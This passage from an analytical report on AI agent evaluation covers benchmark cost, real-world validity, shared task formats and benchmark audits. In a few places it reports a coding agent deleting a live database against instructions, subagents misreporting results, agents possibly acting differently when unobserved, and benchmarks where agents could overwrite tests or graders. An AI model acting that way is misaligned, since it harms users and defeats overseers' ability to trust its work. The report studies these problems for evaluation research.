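Short tests predict results on long tests imperfectly, so evaluators could use them to decide which models need a long test. Ndzomga proposes a staged procedure for leaderboards, in which the operator first uses results from at least five to ten agents to find tasks of middling difficulty. The operator then runs new agents on only those tasks and occasionally runs the full benchmark as a check. If the rank correlation between the two falls below 0.75, the operator chooses a new set of tasks. A safety institute could adapt this by giving every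 model a short test and reserving the long one for models that might be near a threshold.

Suppose an institute has to check 100 model versions, ten of which would cross a danger threshold on a long test. A short test costs $800 per model, about the median for a pass through all seven HAL benchmarks. A long test costs $30,000 per model, enough for ten runs at the CRUX team's budget of $3,000 per research run. Giving all 100 models the long test would cost $3 million. The table shows what happens if only the models with the best short-test scores take the long test, assuming that scores on the two tests are jointly normal.

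| Models given the long test | Total cost | Saving | Missed if the correlation is 0.8 | Missed if the correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | $680,000 | 77% | 2.1 of 10 | 4.9 of 10 |
| Top 40 | $1.28 million | 57% | 0.4 of 10 | 2.4 of 10 |
| Top 60 | $1.88 million | 37% | 0.1 of 10 | 1.0 of 10 |

A correlation of 0.8 would satisfy Ndzomga's rule for a leaderboard, but an institute that tested only the top 20 would miss about two of the ten dangerous models. Testing the top 40 is much safer and still saves more than half the money. If the correlation is only 0.5, even testing the top 60 misses one. Ndzomga's high correlations compare a suite with part of itself, so the institute can't use them to work out which column applies. The correlation is also likely to be lower among frontier models than in a group that includes weak ones, since frontier models differ less.

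The institute could save more by skipping the long test for the models with the highest short scores and asking their developers to add safeguards at once. With a correlation of 0.8, five or six of the top ten would have crossed the threshold. The other four or five would get safeguards they didn't need, which is reasonable if the danger is serious and the safeguards cost little.

To find out how many dangerous models the screen misses, the institute would have to give the long test to some of the models it screened out. A small sample would often miss them. If two of 60 rejected models would have crossed the threshold, long tests on ten chosen at random would cost $300,000 and have only a 31% chance of including at least one of them. But the results would also help the institute estimate the correlation, which it can't do well if it gives long tests only to models with high short scores.

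## Whether test scores predict performance in real work

Even a $30,000 test only approximates the job that a firm or government cares about. The fact that a test's tasks look like work doesn't show that its scores carry over to the job. Designers often call a test realistic because of this resemblance, which is a claim about ecological validity. Researchers have checked whether scores carry over in two main ways. Some ask the people who normally judge the work to judge what the agent produced, and others measure how much time people save when they work with an agent. Several of these studies tested models from 2024 and 2025, so their figures are out of date, but their methods are still useful.

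### Software repairs that pass the tests

SWE-bench Verified counts a software repair as a success if it passes automated tests, but in a real project a maintainer also has to approve it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the two standards. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change.) Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written repairs without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The repairs covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 faults and came from five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

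The maintainers also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% approval scored 50%. On this scale, approval averaged 24 points below the automated score, and roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests were not approved. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

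Some adjustment is clearly necessary, because maintainers turned down about a third of the work that their own projects had once accepted. But the maintainers may have recognised some of the human-written fixes, which would raise the 68% acceptance rate for human work and make the agents look worse by comparison. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

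The automated score also did not reflect differences in code quality between models. GPT-5 passed the tests with 61 repairs and Claude Opus 4 with 60, but GPT-5's code was substantially worse. Approval rates seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. This result weakens when the comparison includes only the best models of their time, so it is poor evidence that the gap is widening.

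Scores from 2026 suggest that models can still pass tests without writing good code. Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a software benchmark from Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI. The same model scores 34.7% on Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-bench, which requires both correct code and good taste. The tasks differ, so the gap reflects both harder work and a stricter standard. Snorkel AI's leaderboard also shows exactly 34.7% for four different models, which is odd enough to warrant caution. Repeating the maintainers' review with 2026 models would give much better evidence.

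### Developers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer), even though the best models of early 2025 could repair 40% to 52% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified on their own. The developers had predicted that AI would make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

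The benchmark and the trial measure different things. In SWE-bench, an agent works alone on a fault described in writing. In the trial, the agent helped an expert who already knew the project but had to spend time instructing it and checking its work.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change.

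The follow-up probably understates the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably deterred others. METR also found that developers who ran several agents at once could not reliably report how long each task had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers. It estimated a 20% speed-up, but its assumptions deliberately favoured AI, and its author does not present the figure as a best guess.

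The slowdown of early 2025 therefore cannot be used to judge current tools. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed matters more for later research, because it shows how inaccurate surveys of self-reported productivity can be. Another difficulty, seen in the follow-up, is that fewer people will agree to work without AI for comparison as they find it more useful.

### Tests built from professional work

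Two benchmarks compare agents' output with that of professionals. OpenAI's GDPval consists of tasks that experts wrote for 44 occupations. The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients on Upwork. In both, human experts judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares them with APEX-Agents, a benchmark from Mercor.

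| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, written by experts | 480, written by experts in banking, consulting and law | 240 real freelance projects |
| Typical output | Text and office documents | Short text answers | 3D models, video, audio and designs |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare with human work | A language model applies a rubric | Experts compare with human work |
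| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

The 74% on GDPval was GPT-5.2 Pro's score. The experts preferred its work on 60% of tasks and rated it equal on 14%. The ordinary GPT-5.2 scored 71% at its highest reasoning effort. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists the same model's RLI score as 2.5% at medium effort.

RLI scores have risen quickly since then. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported 2.5% for the best agent in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The figure was slightly higher at first, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives it as 16.1%.) In October 2026, the Scale Labs leaderboard showed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25%, GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.92%. Opus 5.5's lead over Astra is one project out of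 240. With so few projects, each score has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points when used to estimate performance on similar freelance work.

Better models account for only part of the rise. The first agents had one hour and $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety now allows up to 24 hours and $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and runs each model in its developer's scaffold with a second agent that criticises the work. These changes make the test closer to how a firm would use the models. But nobody has published a score for an old model in the new set-up, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the changes.

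The company Artificial Analysis runs an automated variant of GDPval called GDPval-AA. It uses the 220 public tasks and one scaffold for all models, and Gemini 3 Pro picks the better of two models' answers. Brand and Burnham point out that it leaves out the human work, so it can rank models but can't show how close any of them is to a professional. An employer deciding whether to delegate a task needs that comparison.

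### Why the scores differ so much

Two results suggest that task length doesn't explain the gap between GDPval and the RLI, even though RLI projects take people four times as long. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three benchmarks, but its top score in February was less than half of GDPval's. Within the RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that agents succeeded about as often, or even slightly more often, on projects that took freelancers a long time as on short ones. Agents can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't yet transcribe music that a skilled person writes down quickly. Time horizons therefore describe performance on this kind of work poorly, even though they are useful for software.

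The kind of output explains more of the difference in scores. GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing, such as using a price list to prepare a quote for a medical equipment buyer. One RLI project requires a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of the earbuds' features. An interior designer might write quotes and also draw rooms, so two benchmarks could cover the same occupation and still give very different scores. GDPval and the RLI may not disagree much where their tasks overlap. Early agents' few successes on the RLI included report writing and data retrieval, which resemble GDPval's tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) also found high scores for text. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 judgements of AI output on text tasks, and models from as early as mid-2024 succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that take a person an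 hour and a half.

RLI projects can also fail in more ways. A client who orders a floor plan, a 3D model and several pictures expects them all to show the same house. Scale Labs reviewed early failures and found that 36% involved incomplete work and 15% involved inconsistencies, such as a house that changed between views. In one later project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

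Scores also depend on how designers choose tasks and where they set the pass mark. Mercor's experts revised APEX-Agents tasks to make them harder for models, which may have made them less typical of office work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* gives agents 50 tax assignments with a total of 1,789 files, and counts an attempt as a pass only if it meets 95% of the rubric. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of attempts. The leader on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, another set of professional tasks, passes 46%. These percentages don't measure how much of an occupation AI can do, because none of the benchmarks samples an occupation's tasks in proportion to how often they arise.

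Brand and Burnham expect agents that improve on such benchmarks to also become more useful in practice, but mainly for separate tasks that people delegate to them. Someone still has to decide what needs doing and check the result. They also found that about 5% of GDPval's public tasks have become dated. One is to forecast the energy market in the first half of 2025, but an agent with web access can now look up what happened.

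### Research engineering and research

Agents have beaten human experts at some research tasks with a fixed numerical goal, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering, but the expert reviewers rejected both papers with low scores. This suggests that agents' ability on fixed-goal tasks does not yet extend to open-ended research.

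The reviewers thought the agents had begun well. They praised the literature surveys and said that the first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents then dropped these hypotheses after small experiments on synthetic or hand-picked data. When a benchmark supplies the data and the measure of success, the agent does not have to choose what data to test on or how to judge the result.

Human judgement of research is an uncertain standard. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. The reviewers in the shadow evaluations knew the subject far better than most conference reviewers, but they also knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred approach. Blind reviews of a human paper and the agent's paper on the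 same question would have provided a baseline, like METR's 68% for human repairs. A baseline would probably not have turned either rejection into an acceptance, because the scores were so low and the two reviewers made very similar complaints.

METR put the 80% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at about three hours on its task suite. Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, read an OpenAI chart as showing roughly 15 minutes on real research tasks. This twelvefold gap doesn't show how much real work shortens an agent's horizon, because the first figure is for an Anthropic model and the second is an outsider's reading of a chart about OpenAI's own research. The human times may not be comparable either, because a researcher who knows a project well can finish in minutes what would take METR's newcomers hours. To measure the effect of real conditions, an evaluator would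 have to give one model both sets of tasks, using the same success rate and the same method of timing people.

### Reliability and average accuracy

An agent that does well on average may still be hard to use at work if nobody can tell when it will fail. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each model five times on 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They also reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

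Their overall reliability score is the average of three parts:

- Consistency: whether repeated runs end in the same way, take similar steps and use similar resources.
- Robustness: how much accuracy survives the rewording, the new formats and the faults.
- Predictability: how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.

They report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare but disastrous action.

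Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only a little. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Broken tools did little to reduce performance, but some models did much worse when the same request was phrased differently. Newer models' confidence estimates were closer to their overall success rates, but on GAIA they were no better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones, which matters to someone deciding which answers to check.

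Part of this result comes from how Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs of a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that fails all five runs scores a perfect 1, while a better agent that succeeds on three of the five scores 0.04, although most users would prefer it. Progress on hard tasks can therefore lower the score before raising it. The scores for broken tools and new formats were also close to their maximum, so they had little room to rise. The finding that agents remain inconsistent is sound, but the claim that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how reliability is scored.

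The study also doesn't test whether reliable agents do better in real work. Rabanser and colleagues discuss real failures, such as a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and argue after the fact that their measures could have given early warning. A stronger test would use the reliability scores to predict which agents will cause trouble, then compare those predictions with what happens.

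### What a sandbox can and cannot imitate

Realistic work differs from most benchmarks in ways that affect these results: the goal is often unclear, other people are involved, and some of the standards are unwritten.

Designers can imitate an unclear goal by leaving out information the agent needs. HiL-Bench, another test on the Scale Labs leaderboards, measures whether agents notice such gaps and ask useful questions. Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with about 80%, while GPT-6 Astra scores 65%. But the designers know what is missing and what the right answer is. A real client may not know what they want until they see a first draft, and may then change their mind.

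The people an agent would deal with in real work are harder to simulate. In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer who wants to change a booking, which is good enough to test whether the agent follows the airline's rules. GDPval, APEX-Agents and the RLI include no conversation, and the RLI excludes any project that required direct contact with the client. A simulated customer can be instructed to act impatient or vague, but it can't reproduce a colleague who remembers last month's mistake or a supplier with interests of its own. The CRUX team's app experiment included real reviewers at Apple, so nobody can repeat it exactly.

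Unwritten standards explain many of the maintainers' rejections. Designers can test for these standards in a sandbox once someone has written them down, for example as a rule about how a project names its variables. If the designers also put the rule in the agent's instructions, the agent may do better than it would at work. Hiding the rule but giving the agent plenty of existing code to learn from is closer to a new employee's situation. Evaluators still need human judges for standards that nobody can put into words, such as whether an advertisement looks professional.

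An agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents about the evaluation, then searched the logs and code for signs that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to get a better score. They found none, and the agents had dropped attractive claims that their experiments didn't support. In five cases a subagent invented or misreported a result, but the main agent caught the error each time. This is encouraging evidence of honesty in a test that the agent knows about, but weaker evidence of how the same agent would behave at work, where it may believe that nobody will read the logs. To compare the two, researchers would need to give an agent the same tasks with and without signs of a test, and check whether it had noticed the difference.

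### What a validation study would measure

A study testing whether scores predict performance in real work would start with real jobs, such as every repair or design a firm takes on over three months. The firm would register each job before anyone knew how it would be done. This would prevent the selection that spoiled METR's follow-up, in which developers held back the tasks they wanted to use AI for.

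Several agents could attempt every job, since copying a brief costs little. To measure how much an agent helps a person, the researchers would need to decide by chance which jobs staff did with AI and which without. Reviewers who didn't know who had done the work would judge the agents' output mixed with human output. They would record:

- whether they would accept the work as delivered
- how many hours of correction it needed before they would
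- the total cost, including instructions and checking
- serious errors, including any that came to light months later
- whether the agent succeeded again when it repeated the job.

The hours spent correcting an agent's work are particularly important. An agent that does acceptable work half the time may save a firm a great deal if each failure takes five minutes to spot and fix, but nothing if each takes a day.

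The researchers would also have to publish their predictions in advance. They could use older agents to estimate how acceptance at work depends on test scores, then predict the results for newer ones. Testing the predictions only on the agents used to find the relationship would be too easy. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge, for instance, matched human decisions on the older models used to tune it, but overstated newer models' success by a factor of two to three. The main result should be the size of the prediction error in percentage points, not just whether the test ranked the agents correctly.

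Such a study is affordable. With 200 jobs, the margin of error for an agent that succeeds half the time would be about 7 percentage points. Having people do all 200 jobs would cost about $127,000 at the RLI's average price of $633. Running five agents with budgets of $50 to $150 per job would add $50,000 to $150,000, plus the cost of reviewers' time. The main weakness would be the small number of agents. A test with no predictive value would still rank five agents correctly by chance once in 120 times, and almost correctly much more often. Researchers could reduce this problem by adding agents and by making separate predictions for each kind of job, such as bookkeeping, design and software repair. They could also check whether a bookkeeping test predicts performance in bookkeeping jobs better than a general test does.

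## Whether evaluators can share one set of tasks

Long tasks are expensive to build, and evaluators also have to time people doing them and check that the grader works. Sharing would spread these costs. Evaluators can share a format, so that one organisation's software can run another's tasks. They can share the tasks, so that everyone tests models on the same work. Or they can share results, so that others can use the scores and logs without running the tasks.

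Evaluators can share any one of software, tasks and scores without sharing the other two. METR runs its tests in AISI's software, Inspect, but the two organisations have separate task suites. HAL and UniACE both used TAU-bench but ran it in different software. Epoch AI collects published scores on benchmarks that it doesn't run itself.

### What a packaged task contains

Harbor is a software library that its developers first wrote for Terminal-Bench. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how it stores each task as a folder of files. One file contains the agent's instruction, and another lists what to install for the environment. A test script checks whether the agent succeeded, and a reference solution shows that the task is possible. A settings file records limits such as the time allowed. An evaluator who receives the folder can run the reference solution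 first, and if it fails the tests, something is broken.

Two older formats divide the work differently:

| | METR Task Standard | Inspect | Harbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic unit | Python code for a family of related tasks | A set of test items with a scaffold and a scorer | One folder per task |
| Agent | Left to the evaluator | Part of the evaluation, but replaceable | Separate, with 22 agents supported |
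| Grading | A scoring function or a person | A scorer, which may be a language model | A test script, which may call a language model |

The METR Task Standard, published in 2024, describes only the task. Inspect also supplies the scaffold and logs every run, so an evaluator can share a whole evaluation. Its companion library, Inspect Evals, offers ready-made versions of public tests, including GPQA.

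Without a common format, someone has to connect every agent to every benchmark separately. For Harbor's 22 agents and more than 80 benchmarks, that would take at least 1,760 connections. With a common format, it takes about 100, because each agent and each benchmark has to be connected only once.

A common format doesn't by itself make scores comparable. On ResearchCodeBench, a test of writing code from research papers, GPT-5.4 scored 87% in OpenAI's Codex but under 1% on the same tasks, in the same format, in Terminus-2, a scaffold that works with any company's model. All eight models that Shi and colleagues tested scored under 1% there, so the cause was probably an incompatibility rather than a lack of skill.

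### Converting benchmarks without changing them

Shi and colleagues converted more than 80 benchmarks to Harbor's format. A program and human reviewers checked each conversion, and the team investigated reference solutions that failed. The team also ran parity experiments, which tested the same agent and model with the same settings on the original and converted benchmarks, normally three times each. A conversion passed if the gap between the two average scores was consistent with their standard errors. The table shows a few results.

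| Benchmark | Tasks compared | Original | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 198 of 198 | 87.9% | 87.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 499 of 500 | 56.3% | 54.5% |
| CyberGym (software vulnerabilities) | 10 of 1,507 | 64.0% | 66.0% |
| Frontier-CS (algorithms) | 10 of 172 | 68.9% | 53.4% |
| SWE-smith (software repair) | 100 | 0% | 0% |

This check is easiest to pass when scores are noisy. The two Frontier-CS averages were 15 points apart, but their standard errors were 10 to 12 points, so the team counts the conversion as verified. On SWE-smith, the model solved no tasks in either version, so the matching scores are almost no evidence that the converted tasks work. A stricter rule would set the largest acceptable difference in advance and require enough runs to rule out a larger one.

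The converted version of GAIA2, a test of agents in simulated apps, passed the checks despite a fault. The reference solutions solved all 800 tasks, and GPT-5-mini scored 6% on both the original and converted versions. People who later examined four of the tasks found that the converted version never triggered the simulated events the grader was waiting for, so agents ran out of time whatever they did. The parity experiment had used GAIA2's own agent, which may be why it did not reveal the fault.

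### How the team chose Harbor-Index

Running all the benchmarks is too expensive for most evaluators. The team's own evaluation of eight models on 54 benchmarks cost more than $300,000. Shi and colleagues therefore selected a small suite of hard tasks, called Harbor-Index, in four stages:

1. They ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 6,627 tasks, in two scaffolds and three times in each. They kept the 1,311 tasks on which at most a third of the 18 runs succeeded.
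2. Gemini 3 Flash read records of the runs and rejected tasks whose tests demanded things that the instruction didn't mention, or that were hard only because of details such as formatting. This left 307.
3. Fourteen human reviewers applied the same criteria and kept just over 110, from which three senior reviewers chose 100.
4. Senior reviewers studied how agents had succeeded or failed on each of the 100. They repaired faulty tasks and dropped those that stayed broken or became too easy, which left 82 tasks from 29 benchmarks.

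One pass through the 82 tasks costs between $4 and $293, depending on the model and scaffold. GPT-5.5 in Codex scored highest, at 28%, and its run cost $178. Claude Opus 4.8 came second with 21%, a difference of six tasks. Each configuration ran only once, so a score of 28% has a margin of error of about 10 points as an estimate of performance on similar tasks.

The selection also affects the ranking. The suite includes its tasks partly because Gemini 3.1 Pro failed them, which puts that model at a disadvantage when it is ranked against GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose failures were not used to select tasks.

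Harbor-Index partly measures speed too. The time limit for a task is usually 20% longer than the fastest leading model needed, or up to three hours if every model failed. An agent that would have succeeded with more time is counted as failing, and 31% of all runs produced no answer in time. These limits are far below the 15 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed to break into AISI's hardened network, so the suite can't replace the longest evaluations.

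### What evaluators would save

Suppose five evaluators each spend $100,000 building 20 tasks. With the variances in the earlier cost example and eight runs per task, each would have a margin of error of about 18 points. If they pooled their tasks, each could use all 100, which would reduce the margin to about 8 points at no extra construction cost. At $50 a run, testing a model would cost $40,000 instead of $8,000, but the evaluators could divide the models among themselves and share the results.

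They would also pay for human baselines only once, rather than each timing people on the same tasks.

Evaluators who share a set of tasks would also benefit from each other's repairs. The grading script for DA-Code, a data-science benchmark, needed 11 corrections before it accepted the benchmark's own answers, and anyone who uses the converted version now gets those corrections. Shi and colleagues also released the records of nearly 800,000 runs, which other researchers can re-analyse without paying for new runs.

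A common suite might lose less variety than expected. The team picked 12 of its 54 benchmarks, and each of the other 42 had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with at least one of those 12. However, the models ranged from weak to strong, which raises such correlations. Tests of specialised skills, such as financial analysis, were also hard to predict from the other benchmarks, so a common suite would need to include them or leave them to specialists.

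### Why some evaluators would keep their tasks separate

Packaged tasks are easy to train on because each contains the instruction, environment and automatic grader that reinforcement learning needs. Harbor is also a training platform, so even a developer that excluded every test task from training could train on thousands of others in the same format. Its agents would learn how requirements are usually worded and results checked in such tasks.

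Agents can also find answers during a test. Shi and colleagues found tasks whose instructions contained an identifier that an agent with internet access could use to look up the published answer. In others, the agent and the grader shared a machine, so the agent could have altered the grader. Reviewers now require restricted internet access, hidden identifiers or a separate grader before accepting such tasks.

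Reference solutions to hacking or biology tasks may be too dangerous to publish, so government institutes might share such tasks only among themselves.

A shared suite also stops being useful to every evaluator at once when it becomes too easy. The best models already score over 90% on 13 of the 54 benchmarks in the Harbor study. Evaluators with separate suites are less likely to lose all their useful tests at the same time.

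Finally, a fault in a shared suite could mislead every evaluator in the same way. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks have graders that reject correct work. An agent that can do 80% of the tasks would score about 56%. Five evaluators would all report roughly that figure, and their agreement would make it look correct. If they had used separate suites with different faults, their scores would have differed, which might have led someone to investigate.

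### What audits have found

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to find such faults. (This is Yuxuan Zhu, not the Pengyu Zhu who proposed the unified framework.) The checklist covers outcome validity, which means that an agent that passes the grader has completed the task, and task validity, which means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the relevant ability. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had faults in outcome validity and seven in task validity.

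OpenAI and Epoch AI have audited benchmarks too. In the table, the first four results come from the checklist team, the next two from OpenAI and the last from Epoch AI.

| Benchmark | Fault | Size |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Empty responses pass tasks that are meant to be impossible | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
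| KernelBench | The tests try too few kinds of input | Scores about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites have changed | One agent's score 28 points too low |
| SWE-bench Verified | Tests reject correct solutions | At least 59.4% of 138 audited problems |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Flawed tasks | About 30% of tasks |
| FrontierMath | Errors in the problems | 42% of problems |

Not all of these are errors in real agents' scores. On τ-bench, an agent that reads the airline's rules and rightly refuses to change a ticket also passes, as it should. But the agent that did nothing beat one that used GPT-4o, so the score alone was poor evidence of skill. The 100% on SWE-Lancer is what an agent could score by cheating, and doesn't mean that any agent had cheated.

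OpenAI's 59.4% applies only to problems that models often failed, which are more likely to be faulty than the rest. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the benchmark's tests also accepted incorrect repairs on 5.2% of the problems, enough to put 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions in the wrong order.

Shi and colleagues found that 97% of SWE-Bench Pro's reference solutions passed its tests, although OpenAI considers about 30% of the tasks flawed. Running a reference solution can't reveal that a test is too strict if the test was written to match that solution. In one task, the tests required exact labels and log messages that the instruction never mentioned. The reference solution included them, but another correct solution probably wouldn't.

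Faults are especially common among the hardest tasks, because a broken task looks like a hard one. Human reviewers choosing tasks for Harbor-Index rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken. This problem is more serious for long tasks, since evaluators have few of them and learn most about the newest models from the tasks that older models failed.

The audits are a better reason to check a common suite than to abandon the idea. Private suites also have faults, and fewer people can look for them. Epoch AI keeps most FrontierMath problems private, and 42% of them still had errors. Checking also works, as it did for CVE-Bench, a hacking test. The test credited agents with one kind of database attack whenever a certain command appeared in a log, even if the command had never run. The checklist team found and fixed this fault, which had raised scores by about 33 points.

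### Private tasks, new versions and a paid maintainer

Evaluators could keep most of a common suite private, replace the tasks regularly and publish the old ones so that outsiders can judge their quality. This limits contamination, but it doesn't prevent training on similar tasks. An evaluator who tests a model through a company's API also sends the company the text of every task, and has to rely on a promise that the company won't keep it. At $5,000 a task, replacing 100 tasks a year would cost $500,000, which a group of institutes could afford but most universities could not.

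Numbered versions, as in the unified framework, make clear which tasks a score refers to, but they make scores somewhat harder to compare over time. Shi and colleagues call their suite Harbor-Index 1.0 and plan to keep updating it.

A suite also needs continuous maintenance. Thirteen of OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks broke because website owners redesigned their sites. The Harbor conversions took more than 10,000 review comments, and a team still updates older conversions as the format changes. Academics advance their careers more by creating new benchmarks than by repairing old ones, so this work probably needs paid staff. Who pays them matters because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers, which supported the Harbor experiments, have an interest in how the tasks rank their models. A maintainer with many small funders would depend less on any one of them.

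### Linking separate suites through common tasks

Evaluators who don't want to share a whole suite could each include a few common tasks in their own. Exam boards use this method to compare candidates who sat different papers.

Suppose one evaluator tests Model X on suite A, another tests Model Y on suite B, and the two suites share 20 tasks. On the tasks that aren't shared, Model X completes 60% and Model Y completes 70%, but Model Y may have scored higher because its tasks were easier. On the 20 shared tasks, Model X completes 50% and Model Y completes 40%.

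To link the suites, convert the percentages to odds, which are successes divided by failures. On the common tasks, Model X's odds are 50/50, or 1, and Model Y's are 40/60, or 0.67. Model X's odds are therefore 1.5 times as high. If this ratio is the same on all the tasks, it gives the two missing scores:

| | 20 common tasks | Only in suite A | Only in suite B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | 60% | 78% (predicted) |
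| Model Y | 40% | 50% (predicted) | 70% |

Model X is ahead on both suites, and B is the easier suite. But Model X's lead on the common tasks is only ten successes to eight. With one run per task, the 95% interval for Model Y's predicted score on A is about 22% to 78%. A useful link between the suites needs many more common tasks, or many runs of each common task if those tasks represent both suites well.

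The evaluators must also run the common tasks in the same way. If Model Y has a better scaffold, that advantage will affect the predictions for every other task. The common tasks need the most protection from contamination for the same reason. If Model Y had seen them in training, its predicted score on suite A, which it was never run on, would be too high.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

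Suites with no tasks in common can still be linked if evaluators have run some of the same models on them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use this approach, which is also the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's overall ranking of models. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

Score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

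A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 4, the formula gives a score of 12% for GPT-4 and 90% for GPT-5.

The team had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They used a program to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match these scores. Only differences between capability and difficulty matter, so the team set the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its slope to one. Two benchmarks can be linked through a third even if no model was tested on both.

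The main assumption is that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but find it a useful approximation. Their capability estimates account for 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons, measured on a logarithmic scale. But Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Coding scores are therefore a better guide than the overall number for a buyer who wants a coding agent.

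The method also assumes that a model's scores reflect the same ability no matter how evaluators obtained them, but many scores come from outside sources that used different scaffolds. Shi and colleagues found that one factor explained most of the variation between scores when every model ran in Terminus-2, but a second factor appeared when they added the companies' own scaffolds. For agents, it would be safer to estimate a separate capability for each combination of model and scaffold.

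Difficulty is hardest to estimate for the newest benchmarks. If nearly every model scores close to zero, we can tell that the benchmark is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of such benchmarks. Most of their data also come from mathematics, reasoning and other relatively short tests, so the scale could be wrong for tasks that take days. Google DeepMind, whose models are on the scale, funded the work, but the code is public, so others can check it.

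The great advantage of linking through models is that the tasks can stay secret. An institute could run several well-known models on its private hacking suite and publish only their scores, which would be enough to place the suite on a common scale. Open-weight models are the best choice for this, because evaluators can keep exact copies and run them again years later. But if no open model succeeds on any of the tasks, the institute would have to link the suite through closed models, which their developers can change or withdraw.
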